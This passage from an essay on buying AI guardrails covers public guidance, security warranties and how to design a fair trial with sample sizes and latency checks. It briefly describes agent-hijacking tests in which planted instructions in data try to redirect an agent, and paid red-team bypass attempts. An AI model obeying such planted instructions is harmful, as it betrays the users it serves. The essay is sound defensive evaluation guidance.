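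Public guidance is similar. The US standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the security organisation OWASP publishes a list of ten major risks for applications that use language models. Both can help a buyer decide what to protect against, but neither sets a pass mark. A vendor that advertises "coverage" of OWASP's list has said which attacks its tool looks for, but not how many it finds.

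Public bodies have helped more directly through tests. Britain's AI Security Institute gave a grant to BELLS-O, and NIST has described tests of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent. NIST used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that includes a bank and a travel service. While doing an ordinary task, the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instructions, and the test shows whether it follows them. NIST was testing an agent, but a buyer could run the same scenarios with and without a monitor to see how many attacks the monitor prevents.

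### Warranties as costly signals

A warranty could help buyers identify good tools in a way that a certificate can't, because a warranty costs more for the maker of a bad tool. Suppose a vendor promises $1 million to any customer who suffers a breach that its tool should have stopped. If this happens to 1% of customers a year with a good tool and 5% with a bad one, the promise costs an average of $10,000 per customer each year for the good tool and $50,000 for the bad one. If customers will pay $20,000 more a year for a tool with the warranty, only the maker of the good tool profits by offering it.

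In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore read the terms of 15 warranties on security products. Ten covered only repair or replacement of a faulty product. The other five paid for some consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties. Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties transferred too little risk to repair the market.

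Exclusions further reduced the sellers' risk of having to pay. A backup company wouldn't pay for breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A monitoring company paid only for attacks by "APTs", the most sophisticated groups, although cruder attacks should be easier to detect.

*Lemons and Liability*, a talk by Woods at the Black Hat security conference, reported 14 such warranties with stated limits by early 2023. One warranty's $5 million limit fell to $250,000 for customers with 500 terabytes of data or less, and makers of software that protects individual computers often paid at most $1,000 per machine. At that rate, a customer with 100 computers in the example above could claim at most $100,000. If exclusions also ruled out nine in ten breaches, the warranty would cost the good vendor $100 per customer and the bad one $500. Both could easily afford that, so buyers could no longer use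 the warranty to tell them apart.

Woods found that products with warranties averaged 4.81 in buyer ratings on Gartner's review site, compared with 4.46 for those without. He took this as evidence that warranties signal quality. The ratings are modest support at best, because they measure satisfaction, and vendors that can afford warranties may also have better customer service.

A warranty's terms can be more useful to buyers than its payout. One source code review company's warranty excluded previously unknown flaws, from which buyers can infer what such a review is likely to miss. Other vendors required customers to maintain the product in specified ways, or even to hand over control of its settings. Woods and Moore thought the disclosure of such terms was the warranties' most valuable feature, because it stops vendors from exaggerating what their products do.

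The reinsurer Munich Re has backed AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018 through a product called aiSure. Such a guarantee needs a measurable level of performance. A guardrail vendor, for example, could promise a minimum detection rate on attacks that the buyer keeps secret. A promise to pay for "harm caused by AI" would be weaker, because the two sides could argue for years about what the guardrail should have stopped.

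### A trial that would inform a purchase

A useful trial starts with the buyer's own traffic. A bank could take 10,000 recent messages to its chatbot, remove personal details and run them through each guardrail. Staff would then read every flagged message without knowing which guardrail flagged it. If each of three guardrails flags 1% of messages, staff have at most 300 to read. This gives a good estimate of each guardrail's false-positive rate on the bank's own messages.

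Harmful messages are too rare in ordinary traffic to measure detection, so the buyer has to write some and keep them unpublished. They should cover the harms that worry this buyer, in the languages its customers use. The number needed depends on the difference the buyer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about this many items per product:

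| Difference to detect | Items needed per product |
|---|---|
| 95% detection or 90% | 430 harmful |
| 95% detection or 94% | 8,200 harmful |
| 1% false positives or 2% | 2,300 harmless |

With 100 harmful items, a trial would detect the difference between a product that catches 95% of them and one that catches 90% about a quarter of the time. Running every product on the same items can reduce the number needed, to about 155 if the better product catches everything the other one does. Writing 430 items at five minutes each would take one person 36 hours, which is little work for a purchase that takes most of a year.

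The buyer also needs to put the products on comparable settings, for example by adjusting each one until it flags 1% of the bank's harmless messages, before comparing detection rates. It should choose the settings on one half of the items and measure the results on the other half, because using the same items for both, as a "Max F1" score does, inflates the results.

The buyer should include a general model with a short instruction in the trial as a baseline. Such models matched the best specialised guardrails on moderation in BELLS-O. If a product detects no more than the general model and raises as many false alarms, the buyer would be paying for speed, convenience or support, which may still be worth the price. The buyer should also run the chatbot with no guardrail to find out how many attacks the underlying model refuses.

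A guardrail with a low average response time can still be slow on some requests. In GuardionAI's benchmark, half of the requests to Google's guardrail took less than 0.4 seconds, but one in ten took more than 1.5 seconds. Customers would notice those delays, and the buyer might then switch the guardrail off. It therefore makes sense for buyers to measure speed at the busiest time of day and to record the slowest response times as well as the typical ones.

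A fixed set of test items can't show how well a product resists an attacker who adapts. To test this, the buyer needs skilled testers with no tie to the vendor, who get the same goals and the same number of attempts against each product. Suppose one guardrail stops 95% of attempts and another stops 99%. If attempts are independent, a tester with 20 tries gets past the first 64% of the time and the second 18%. The buyer could pay for each demonstrated bypass, as Vercel did with its firewall.

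Buyers should write down before the trial which results would make them reject a product. In *Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an AI Security Product*, Zeltser (2026) warns that vendors sometimes present planned features as if customers could already use them, so a trial should include only what the vendor can deliver that day. The test items are worth keeping because a new owner may change a product or drop it. By July 2026, acquirers had absorbed more than one in ten of the products catalogued in *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026).

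The contract could let the buyer repeat the trial after every major update, with some new test items each time, and leave without penalty if detection falls below an agreed level. A vendor with a poor product would lose more customers under this clause than one with a good product. A vendor's willingness to sign it would therefore be better evidence that the product works than a long list of customers, even before the buyer repeats the test.
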